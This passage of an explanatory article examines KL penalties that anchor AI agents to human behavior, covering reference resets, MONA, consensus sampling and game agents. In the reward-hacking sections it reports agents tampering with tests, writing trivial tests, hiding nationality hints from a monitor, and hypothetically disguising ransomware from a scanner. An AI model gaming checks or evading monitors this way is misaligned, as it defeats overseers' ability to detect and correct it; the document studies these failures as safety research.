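Most of the divergence occurred in the first few replies. After several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts more silence, so the agent can stay silent with little further divergence. The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens without raising the budget. This halved the average divergence per token, but empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20.

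GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the agent with the larger budget, counting the base model as having a budget of zero. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
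| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something the reference does in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you," though nobody counted. If they are right, the agent was further from people than from the model of people, as in the coin example.

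The experiment supports two steps of the argument: that a model of human text gives some probability to simple behavior that people would hardly ever show, and that reward training can amplify that behavior within a modest KL budget. It does not test whether near-optimal policies are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The researchers also didn't include an unprecedented event or vary the amount of training data, so the theorem's main claims remain untested. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and their reward training were too weak to produce the full failure.

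### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy keeps the KL penalty but uses a more cautious reference policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed this policy in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) for imitating a person without any reward. An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages over its models of the person. The cautious version, which Cohen and colleagues call pessimistic, gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

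Suppose a coding agent meets an unfamiliar server error, and two equally likely models of the human engineer remain plausible:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Undo the last update | 30% | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Delete the database | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask the engineer | – | – | – | 20% |

An agent with a KL budget of about 3 nats could delete the database every time if its reference were the average, but no finite budget would let it delete the database at all if its reference were the pessimistic imitator.

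The guarantee requires the imitator's set of plausible models to include the true description of the person. A setting called α determines how unlikely a model can become before the imitator excludes it. If α is less than δ times the true model's initial weight, the true model remains in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it remains there, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a KL budget measured against the imitator also limits divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

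The imitator also asks for help less and less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of its probability of asking at each step have a finite expected sum over all future steps. In a toy test, the imitator took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly stop matching that client's tastes. The imitator had about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client left. The proven limit is far weaker than this result. If all the models started with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubes would be about 10^50, which is too large to restrict a run of this length.

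The method is also intractable, and nobody knows how to approximate it for a large language model. An ensemble of separately trained models could stand in for the set of plausible models. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. In practice, the set of models will rarely contain an exact description of the person. The method also requires someone to be available to answer questions.

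Cohen and colleagues concede that any KL penalty against radically inhuman behavior could limit superhuman performance. They claim to offer a path only to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". A company that sells better-than-human results has reason to loosen the anchor to human behavior, but the remedy would tighten it and add the cost of human help.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that works with existing models. The algorithm draws an output from one of several models at random, then checks how probable that output is under each of them. The higher the lowest of these probabilities are, the more often it accepts the output. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it gives no answer. The developer chooses a number s, and the risk of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.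 Suppose two models cause a harm once in a million responses and a third causes it every time. With s = 2 and R = 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000, and the developer doesn't need to know which model is the harmful one.

The method needs models that give similar probabilities to the same outputs, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. If each attempt succeeds once in 1,000 times, ten attempts produce no answer 99% of the time. The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't cover harms that build up over several interactions. The method also doesn't help if the models share a fault. Models trained on similar text might all allow for a silent teacher, and their agreement would then count in favor of silence.

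### Do human-like sentences prevent inhuman plans?

Experience with language models gives some reason to think that anchoring works better than the theorem suggests. Game-playing agents and simulated robots of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to raise their scores, such as walking absurdly or exploiting errors in the simulator. Some people who follow AI safety argue that language models do this less because their training starts from human text and stays near it. An action that would be bizarre for a person starts with a tiny probability, so the model rarely takes it during training and is rarely rewarded for it.

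Laidlaw and colleagues provide some support for this view. In their language-model test, the reference model scored 16.4 on the true reward, which was supplied by a larger reward model. Training on the proxy reward lowered the score to 9.2 without a penalty and raised it slightly, to 16.8, with a KL penalty. The contrast between game agents and language models is weaker evidence that the penalty helps, because language models are also much larger and learn to imitate human text before they receive any reward.

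Language models may stay close to their starting point even without a KL penalty. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared models trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards to their base models. In a model trained without the penalty, more than 83% of token choices had almost the same probabilities as in the base model. Where the probabilities changed substantially, the new first choice was usually among the base model's top three.

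Critics reply that the penalty constrains a model's wording more than its plans. A model can write pages of natural English that lead to a decision to cheat, and only the few tokens that express the decision need to differ much from what the reference model would write. A strict limit on total divergence over a whole episode would restrict plans too, but a loose per-token penalty may not, because those few tokens barely change the average.

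Further results in *Sparse but Critical* support this reply. The researchers had the base model attempt problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and inserted the trained model's choices at 7.8% of the tokens. Accuracy rose from 8% to 44%, matching the trained model's. When they inserted the base model's choices at about 10% of the tokens in the trained model's answers, accuracy fell back to about 8%, although most of the inserted words looked reasonable in context. A few small changes can therefore determine how a long piece of reasoning ends. The trained model's choices improved the answers in these tests, so the results don't show how often such changes lead to cheating.

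Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in June 2026 that a KL penalty can also make a model's written reasoning a less faithful account of what the model does.

In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter raised a more basic objection to the argument about new situations. Reward training has to extrapolate too, the commenter pointed out, and if past rewards are a good guide to the reward in a new situation, past behavior is probably a good guide to what would be normal there. Another commenter answered that rewards extrapolate further than behavior. Winning a chess game, arriving safely or curing malaria is a success even if no person would take some of the steps along the way. Better-than-human results may depend on those steps, for which the reference policy has the least human behavior to draw on.

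## What the anchor costs in performance

An agent that stays close to human behavior can still do better than the people it learned from. People know how to do many things but succeed at them only some of the time, and training can make an agent do them reliably. The anchor limits performance when better results require something that people almost never do.

### How an anchored agent can beat its demonstrators

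Suppose a job takes ten steps. At each step, a demonstrator has a 60% chance of taking the right action and otherwise makes one of many different mistakes. A demonstrator then completes the whole job correctly about 0.6% of the time. An agent that always takes the most common action completes it every time, even though most demonstrators would take the same action at any given step. The agent's KL divergence from the demonstrators is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, per step and 5.1 nats for the whole job. This works because the demonstrators' mistakes differ. If most demonstrators make the same mistake at one step, the agent makes it every time.

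Selection helps in a similar way when a developer can check the results. Suppose a model of human engineers fixes a difficult bug in 5% of its attempts, and unit tests show which attempts worked. If the developer samples 60 attempts and keeps the best one, it will be a real fix about 95% of the time, and the selected outputs will diverge from the original model by no more than 3.1 nats. Training with a KL penalty can build much the same improvement into the policy, so that a single attempt usually succeeds and the company pays for one attempt per task instead of 60.

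### Strategies that people almost never use

A KL budget limits rare successes as well as rare harms. With a budget of 1 nat, an agent could use a one-in-a-million strategy in at most 9.5% of tasks, whether the strategy is brilliant or disastrous.

A KL penalty is easier to overcome, because a high enough reward outweighs it. If a strategy earns 0.2 more than anything else, and the reference uses it once in a million tasks, the best policy uses it in most tasks once β falls below about 0.014. If the reference uses it once in a trillion tasks, the threshold is about 0.007, so in theory halving β is enough to reach a strategy that is a million times rarer.

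But the agent also has to find the strategy. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the agent tries, and an agent that starts at the reference would need about a trillion attempts to try this strategy once, however loose the penalty. Training can realistically reach such a strategy only through a series of smaller improvements, each common enough for the agent to find from the one before.

### Coverage collapse

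A model can lose the ability to produce the best response during training, even if it produced that response fairly often at the start. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study how this happens in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. Coverage is the probability a policy gives to the good responses that training needs to find. They measure it by the average number of attempts the policy needs to produce a best response, so a lower number means better coverage.

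The paper's main negative result concerns REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which the common methods for training language models descend. The result uses a task on which the starting model needs at most six attempts to find the best response. To come within ε of the maximum reward and stay there, REINFORCE must first pass through a policy that needs roughly e^(1/√ε) attempts. Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 attempts for a shortfall of 1% and 485 million for 0.25%. The number of training steps grows at least as fast. Best-of-n sampling from the starting model would find the best response in a handful of attempts.

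The cause is that each update of the algorithm changes a response's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward. Suppose the best response has a probability of 1/6 and a reward of 1, a decent response has a probability of 1/2 and a reward of 0.9, and a thousand responses with a reward of 0 share the remaining 1/3. The average reward is 0.62. With a learning rate of 1, the first update raises the decent response's score by 0.14 and the best response's by only 0.06. A response becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average, which here is 0.08. The best response therefore becomes less likely, even though the average reward goes up. In the task that Huang and colleagues construct, this continues until the best response is so rare that it hardly affects training.

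A strong KL penalty would prevent the collapse but would also hold the agent near the reference. If training solves the penalized problem exactly, the shortfall from the maximum reward is at most β · ln C, where C is the number of attempts that the reference needs. With C = 6 and rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of no more than 1% requires a β of about 0.0056. In the constructed task, a penalty that weak barely restrains the agent until coverage has become exponentially worse. The theorem holds for every β, even when the algorithm computes its updates without sampling error.

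### Reference resets

Huang and colleagues show that reference resets solve this problem. The developer trains with a strong penalty, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats. Each round is easy because its target lies close to the current reference, and the improvements accumulate. If training solves every round exactly, the policy after t rounds is

```
π_t(a) = π_ref(a) · exp( t · r(a)/β ) / Z
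```

where π_ref is the original reference. After t rounds, the agent has reached the same policy that a single fixed anchor with a penalty of β/t would allow. In the example above, 179 rounds at β = 1 guarantee a shortfall of no more than 1%, and the best response never becomes less likely along the way.

Real training solves each round only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that if the errors are small enough, then for most prompts, every policy during training still produces a best response at least half as often as the starting model does. For a simplified type of policy, they also prove that the number of training steps grows roughly with 1/ε³ instead of exponentially. Their results cover single responses to a prompt, and they leave multi-turn tasks to future work.

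The same formula applies to safety. In the earlier example of a coding agent, resets at β = 1 would raise tampering from 0.2% of attempts after one round to 4.9% after ten and 99.6% after fifty, when the policy would be almost 7 nats from the original reference. No single round moves the policy by more than 0.02 nats, so a developer who monitors only the divergence from the current reference sees a tightly anchored agent throughout. The penalty does not limit the total distance from the human starting point. That distance stops growing only when the agent always does whatever scores highest, and the rarer that behavior was among people, the larger the final distance.

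When the reward is flawed, coverage collapse can act as an accidental safeguard. The "best" response in the theorem is the one with the highest reward, which for the coding agent is tampering. With a fixed anchor, training might have stalled at the clever fix before reaching tampering, but resetting the anchor removes that obstacle.

*Scaling Up RL*, a 2025 report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes using the method to train a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), but it could still come to dominate the objective as training went on. The researchers therefore reset the reference when scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on programming contests dropped sharply. The final model beat the starting model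 by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on code and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format. The original reference was a model trained on the outputs of another AI system, DeepSeek-R1, so even the first anchor was some way from human behavior.

Evidence also suggests that resets can reduce reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets led training away from the sharp peaks where reward hacks often occur, toward regions where the proxy reward was more accurate. Resets also improved results on a summarization task. An agent that moves far from its original reference therefore won't necessarily exploit the proxy. But its behavior then depends on whether the reward is accurate in the regions it reaches, and the original human data no longer provide a second safeguard.

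### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

How much an anchor reduces performance depends on how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting point. One view is that this training only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do. If so, a developer gains little by letting the agent move further from the starting model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after training with verifiable rewards, and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion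 parameters solved about 9% more problems at 128 attempts than its trained version. The results for code and for problems with images were similar.

In one training run, the model's success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share it solved within 256 attempts fell. On a hard mathematics test, the starting model could already solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. Because a model can reach a right answer by luck, the researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its attempts contained valid reasoning.

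Yue and colleagues also tested the anchor by adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001. Single-attempt performance stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower. This fits the theorem by Huang and colleagues that a weak fixed anchor fails to preserve coverage.

The other side of the dispute rests partly on ProRL, a method for prolonged training with reference resets that NVIDIA researchers published in 2025. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for distance from a fixed reference comes to dominate. ProRL's developers argue that longer training lets a model solve some problems that the starting model failed even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026).

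Results from 2026 suggest that both effects occur. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and gave it up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In most comparisons, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better than the starting model with one attempt but worse with 1,024. Success with 1,024 attempts rose mostly where it had been low before training. On a planning puzzle that the starting model rarely solved, for example, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

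Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that the two models used on 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the starting model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in any of the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. This doesn't prove that those strategies were new, because a strategy that the starting model uses in 5% of its responses would be missing from all 16 responses 44% of the time.

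The total number of problems a model can solve can also hide both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total fell. When the researchers trained only on problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, the total rose above the starting model's on difficult tests. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests another reason why researchers usually see sharpening: the model has often already studied solutions to the same problems before reinforcement learning begins. When the model had not studied those solutions first, reinforcement learning improved results with both one attempt and 32.

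Other tests found little expansion. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the starting model finished eight attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. By this measure, training mostly helped models finish within the length limit and answer reliably, and rarely let them solve new problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised one model's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be one problem.

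*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from mathematics and code. *KARL* (2026) is an exception, describing agents that search for information over many steps. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result from two attempts beat the starting model's best from 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to show what the starting model could never do, but an improvement that large is worth money to anyone who pays per attempt.

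The dispute matters less for safety than it may seem to. A test with 256 attempts can miss anything that the starting model does much less than once in 256 attempts, so behavior that looks new may only be rare. Sharpening alone can also turn an act that the reference commits once in a thousand attempts into one that the agent commits every time. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can get past the ceiling by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, with no reinforcement learning on the model itself. A model trained this way solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts. A developer can therefore keep a tight anchor and still gain performance by choosing a more capable, and possibly less human, reference.

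### What a stronger penalty costs

One experiment that measures the performance lost to a stronger KL penalty comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that show no visible sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to be malicious and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed recognizable traces of the instruction, then trained a 7-billion-parameter student model to reproduce the sequences. A larger model then judged 29.6% of the student's answers to open-ended questions to be misaligned.

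The researchers then repeated the training with KL penalties of different strengths and compared these with a penalty aimed only at the unwanted trait. To build the targeted penalty, they measured how an instruction to be malicious changed the probabilities that the original model gave to a fixed set of answers. Every five training steps, they checked whether the student was moving in that direction and penalized only movement outside a narrow band.

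| Training | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% | – |
| KL penalty, strength 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% | −0.7 |
| KL penalty, strength 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% | −3.5 |
| KL penalty, strength 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% | −8.8 |
| KL penalty, strength 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% | −12.3 |
| Penalty aimed at the trait | 6.5% | 99.9% | 0.0 |

The KL penalty suppressed the trait, but it also suppressed useful learning. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have a clear reason to weaken it. The aimed penalty removed most of the problem with no measurable loss of accuracy, though its result varied considerably among the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. When the researchers used it on another model to suppress preferences for particular animals, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.3 points.

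These numbers may not carry over to agents, because the student in the experiment learned by imitating a teacher, without reinforcement learning. The task was also unusual, since the data the student had to learn also carried the trait. More fundamentally, a developer can aim a penalty only at a trait that somebody has thought of. A KL penalty reduces performance more partly because it also covers harms that nobody has foreseen. Liu and colleagues list large or unknown sets of traits, and models that find ways around the measurement, as open problems.

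### Approval instead of precedent

Another way to avoid the ceiling is to let an agent do things that people have never done, provided that an overseer can see in advance why they would help. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method of this kind from Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow from it, including much later ones. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and the overseer's judgment of how useful it will be:

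```
ordinary training:   maximize   reward now + expected later rewards
MONA:                maximize   reward now + overseer's approval of this step
```

The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human judgments or another AI system. Ordinary training can reward an agent for an odd-looking step that leads to a high reward later. MONA doesn't count later rewards toward earlier steps, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick over several steps, even one the overseer would not have recognized.

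Farquhar and colleagues tested this on tasks that reward an agent for cheating over two or more steps. In one task, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA, it got a lower score during training but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests it never saw.

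In another task, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. The ordinary agent learned to hint at nationality by describing an English applicant's finances in a more negative tone than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect the hints. The MONA agent made decisions about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

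The protection depends on where the approval comes from. The overseer has to judge whether a step seems sensible without seeing how it turned out. When the researchers instead based approval of the summary on the loan decision that a frozen model made from it, the hints about nationality came back. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies this dependence by replacing perfect approval with noisy, mistaken and learned versions. It uses the third of the original test tasks, a simple grid world where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice.

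MONA prevents an agent from learning from results. If a strange-looking step turns out to work, training won't reinforce it unless the overseer already saw the point. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first took it for a mistake and later thought it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. The ceiling on performance is still higher than with imitation, because people can often recognize a good step that they would not have thought of themselves. But it is lower than with ordinary training, and somebody has to provide all the judgments.

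MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test outputs. The agent still has an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is. And a model may have learned other ways to cheat before this training begins.

Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA would probably reduce performance, so they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, but warned that monitoring also has limits. In their example, an agent trained to make a profit discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A scanner for malicious code would catch the ransomware. But if the developer then penalized the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raised an alarm, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognized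 it.

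## Games: where human examples were dropped and where they were kept

In most games, developers can directly reward what they want, which is winning, so there is little reward hacking for a human anchor to prevent. Games therefore show what else human examples contribute. In Go, developers dropped them and got a stronger program. In StarCraft II, an agent needed them to find good strategies, and in Diplomacy, an agent trained without them cooperated badly with people.

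### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly by imitating human players. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from expert games, improved it through self-play (training an agent against copies of itself), and added a search that looks several moves ahead. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016.

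*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and never saw a human game. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search uses the network to run 1,600 simulations of possible continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network's outputs to better match the search's choices and the actual winners, and the next round uses the improved network. Each round starts from the agent's own latest play, much as with reference resets, and nothing in training keeps that play close to human play.

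After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 specialized chips against its opponent's 48. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had started from human games and had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

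The 100–0 result overstates the effect of removing human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The larger AlphaGo Zero was about 1,450 points ahead of the version that played Lee. It was 327 points ahead of AlphaGo Master, which is a fairer comparison because it used the same network design and learning algorithm. But AlphaGo Master also relied on some handcrafted features, so its human games may not explain the whole gap.

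Silver and colleagues also compared self-play with pure imitation. They trained a network of the same design to predict moves in a collection of amateur games, then tested it and the self-play network on professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 49.0% |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 51.3% |

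The human-trained network was better at predicting what people would do, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, according to the paper's data table, although the main text states the opposite.

The gap in move prediction is small for a program that had never seen a person play. AlphaGo Zero and the professionals often chose the same move, presumably because it was a good one. An agent without any anchor can therefore look human in most situations, so a high rate of agreement with people doesn't show that an agent is anchored to them. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner openings, then came to prefer variations that professionals didn't know. It learned ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners study early, only late in training.

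Silver and colleagues gave two reasons for avoiding human data: it is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and it may limit performance. Scientific American quoted a DeepMind blog post that described the new method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Neither reason is about customers, though both would appeal to a company with customers.

The approach soon spread to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports superhuman play in chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by a program given only the rules. The approach now also needs much less computing power. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program to roughly AlphaGo's level in five months on seven graphics processors, without human games or any search during training.

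### Why AlphaStar kept a penalty toward human play

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command hundreds of units in real time. An agent has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, sees only part of the map, and takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) presents AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent that used human games throughout its training.

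The researchers explain why with the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. Aircraft might be better, but only if the agent constructs the right buildings, produces the aircraft and flies them skillfully. If it does any part of this badly, it loses more games than before, so training pushes it back to ground units. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the whole sequence, but human games contain complete examples of it.

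AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. It then trained on wins and losses, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy. In some training games it also received an extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings. Starting from human play would not have been enough, because without the penalty the agent could abandon a strategy before learning to use it well.

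The researchers measured the effect of each use of human data in a simplified setting, with one map and shorter training. A program that never acts has a rating of 0.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then free training on reward | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty toward the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with extra rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

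Training on reward without an anchor raised the imitation-trained agent's rating by only 84 Elo points. Adding a KL penalty for departing from human play raised it by another 380, enough to beat the unanchored agent in about nine games out of ten. In this test, loosening the anchor would have made the agent weaker. Longer training might narrow the gap, but the unanchored agent would still have to rediscover the strategies it had abandoned.

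AlphaStar rose above the level of its demonstrators despite the penalty. The imitation policy ranked above 84% of human players on the game's official online service, and the final agent ranked above 99.8%. The anchor may also have prevented some unwanted behavior. The interface let AlphaStar select units anywhere on the map more freely than people can, but Vinyals and colleagues report that it didn't seem to exploit this advantage, and they credit its human starting point.

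Agents can also solve the exploration problem without human examples. OpenAI trained an agent for Dota 2, another complex video game, without human games, but experts designed detailed rewards to guide it. Later work on Diplomacy showed that better search can also replace demonstrations. As training methods improve, agents may therefore no longer need human examples to guide exploration.

### Opponents and partners

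In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. If x* is one player's equilibrium strategy, u is that player's average result and v is the result at equilibrium, then

```
u(x*, y)  ≥  v     for every opponent strategy y
```

This is because the opponent's equilibrium strategy is already a best reply to x*, so any other reply leaves the opponent no better off and therefore the first player no worse off. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. So in a balanced game, an agent that has learned an equilibrium strategy can avoid losing to people on average without knowing how they play.

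This guarantee fails when players can gain by cooperating. Suppose two allied armies can capture a province if one attacks while the other supports it. Either army can attack, and both arrangements are equilibria. If people let the northern army attack nine times out of ten, an agent trained with copies of itself may still settle on the southern one. It then succeeds only one time in ten with human partners. More self-play won't correct this, because the agent already succeeds every time with its copies.

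Language is a more extreme case. Agents that develop a way to communicate through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy tests this distinction well. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centers. They all write their orders at the same time, and an order to support another unit works only if it exactly matches what that unit does. The game is zero-sum, but two players can cooperate at the expense of a third, so the two-player guarantee doesn't apply. Much of the research uses a version called no-press, in which players can't send messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

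*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely through self-play. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn, so the training procedure looked for new ones by taking combinations that already worked well and changing the orders of a few neighboring units. This successfully replaced human examples in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where DORA scored 78% over 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck.

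In the seven-player game, the researchers tested one agent against six copies of another. If all seven played equally well, each would score 14.3% on average. SearchBot is an earlier agent trained on human games.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| Agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
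| Agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA played very well among its own copies but scored below average among agents with human habits. It also did badly among agents from another run of the same training procedure, and a single agent from that run scored only 3.2% among copies of DORA. The two runs had settled on incompatible ways of playing, so lack of skill was not the whole problem.

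The agent that started from human games did best against SearchBot when Bakhtin and colleagues stopped training early and kept the human-trained network that proposed its moves frozen throughout. Both choices kept it closer to human play. It still did badly among copies of DORA, so learning to play well with human-like partners had not taught it to play well with everyone.

### piKL, Diplodocus and Cicero

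Imitating people would solve the partner problem, but imitators tend to play worse than the people they learned from. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL. Each player maximizes the usual KL-penalized objective, with the expected score as the reward and π_human, a policy trained to imitate people, as the reference. The expected score depends on what the other players do, and they are planning too, so the method works in rounds. It calculates the average score Q(a) that each action would have earned against the others' choices so far, then sets the probability of each action in proportion to

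```
exp( ( Q(a) + β · ln π_human(a) ) / ( κ + β ) )
```

The number κ shrinks toward zero over the rounds. Once it is negligible, the expression becomes π_human(a) · exp(Q(a)/β), which is the exact solution for a single agent with Q(a) as the reward. The method treats every other player the same way, as someone who looks for good moves but keeps human habits. In Diplomacy, the resulting policy predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and played much better.

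Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built piKL into self-play training to produce an agent called Diplodocus. People differ in how much they rely on habit, so the method draws β at random for each player in each round of planning. During games, β ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1.

Diplodocus itself then plays at β = 0.0001, except on the first turn. A player with β = 0.1 would choose a one-in-a-million action as readily as one that people nearly always take only if it raised the expected score by about 1.4, which is impossible because scores run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.0001, a gain of 0.0014 is enough. The penalty thus serves far more to model the other players than to restrain the agent. Diplodocus also considers at most 30 likely actions per turn, which keeps it near the play it learned in training.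 Still, adding human data to make an agent cooperate well doesn't necessarily limit what the agent itself may do.

The researchers tested four agents in a tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The ranks in the table come from Elo ratings of the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games. BRBot had no penalty on its own play but trained against a close imitation of people.

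| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (stronger penalties in training) | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low (weaker penalties in training) | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

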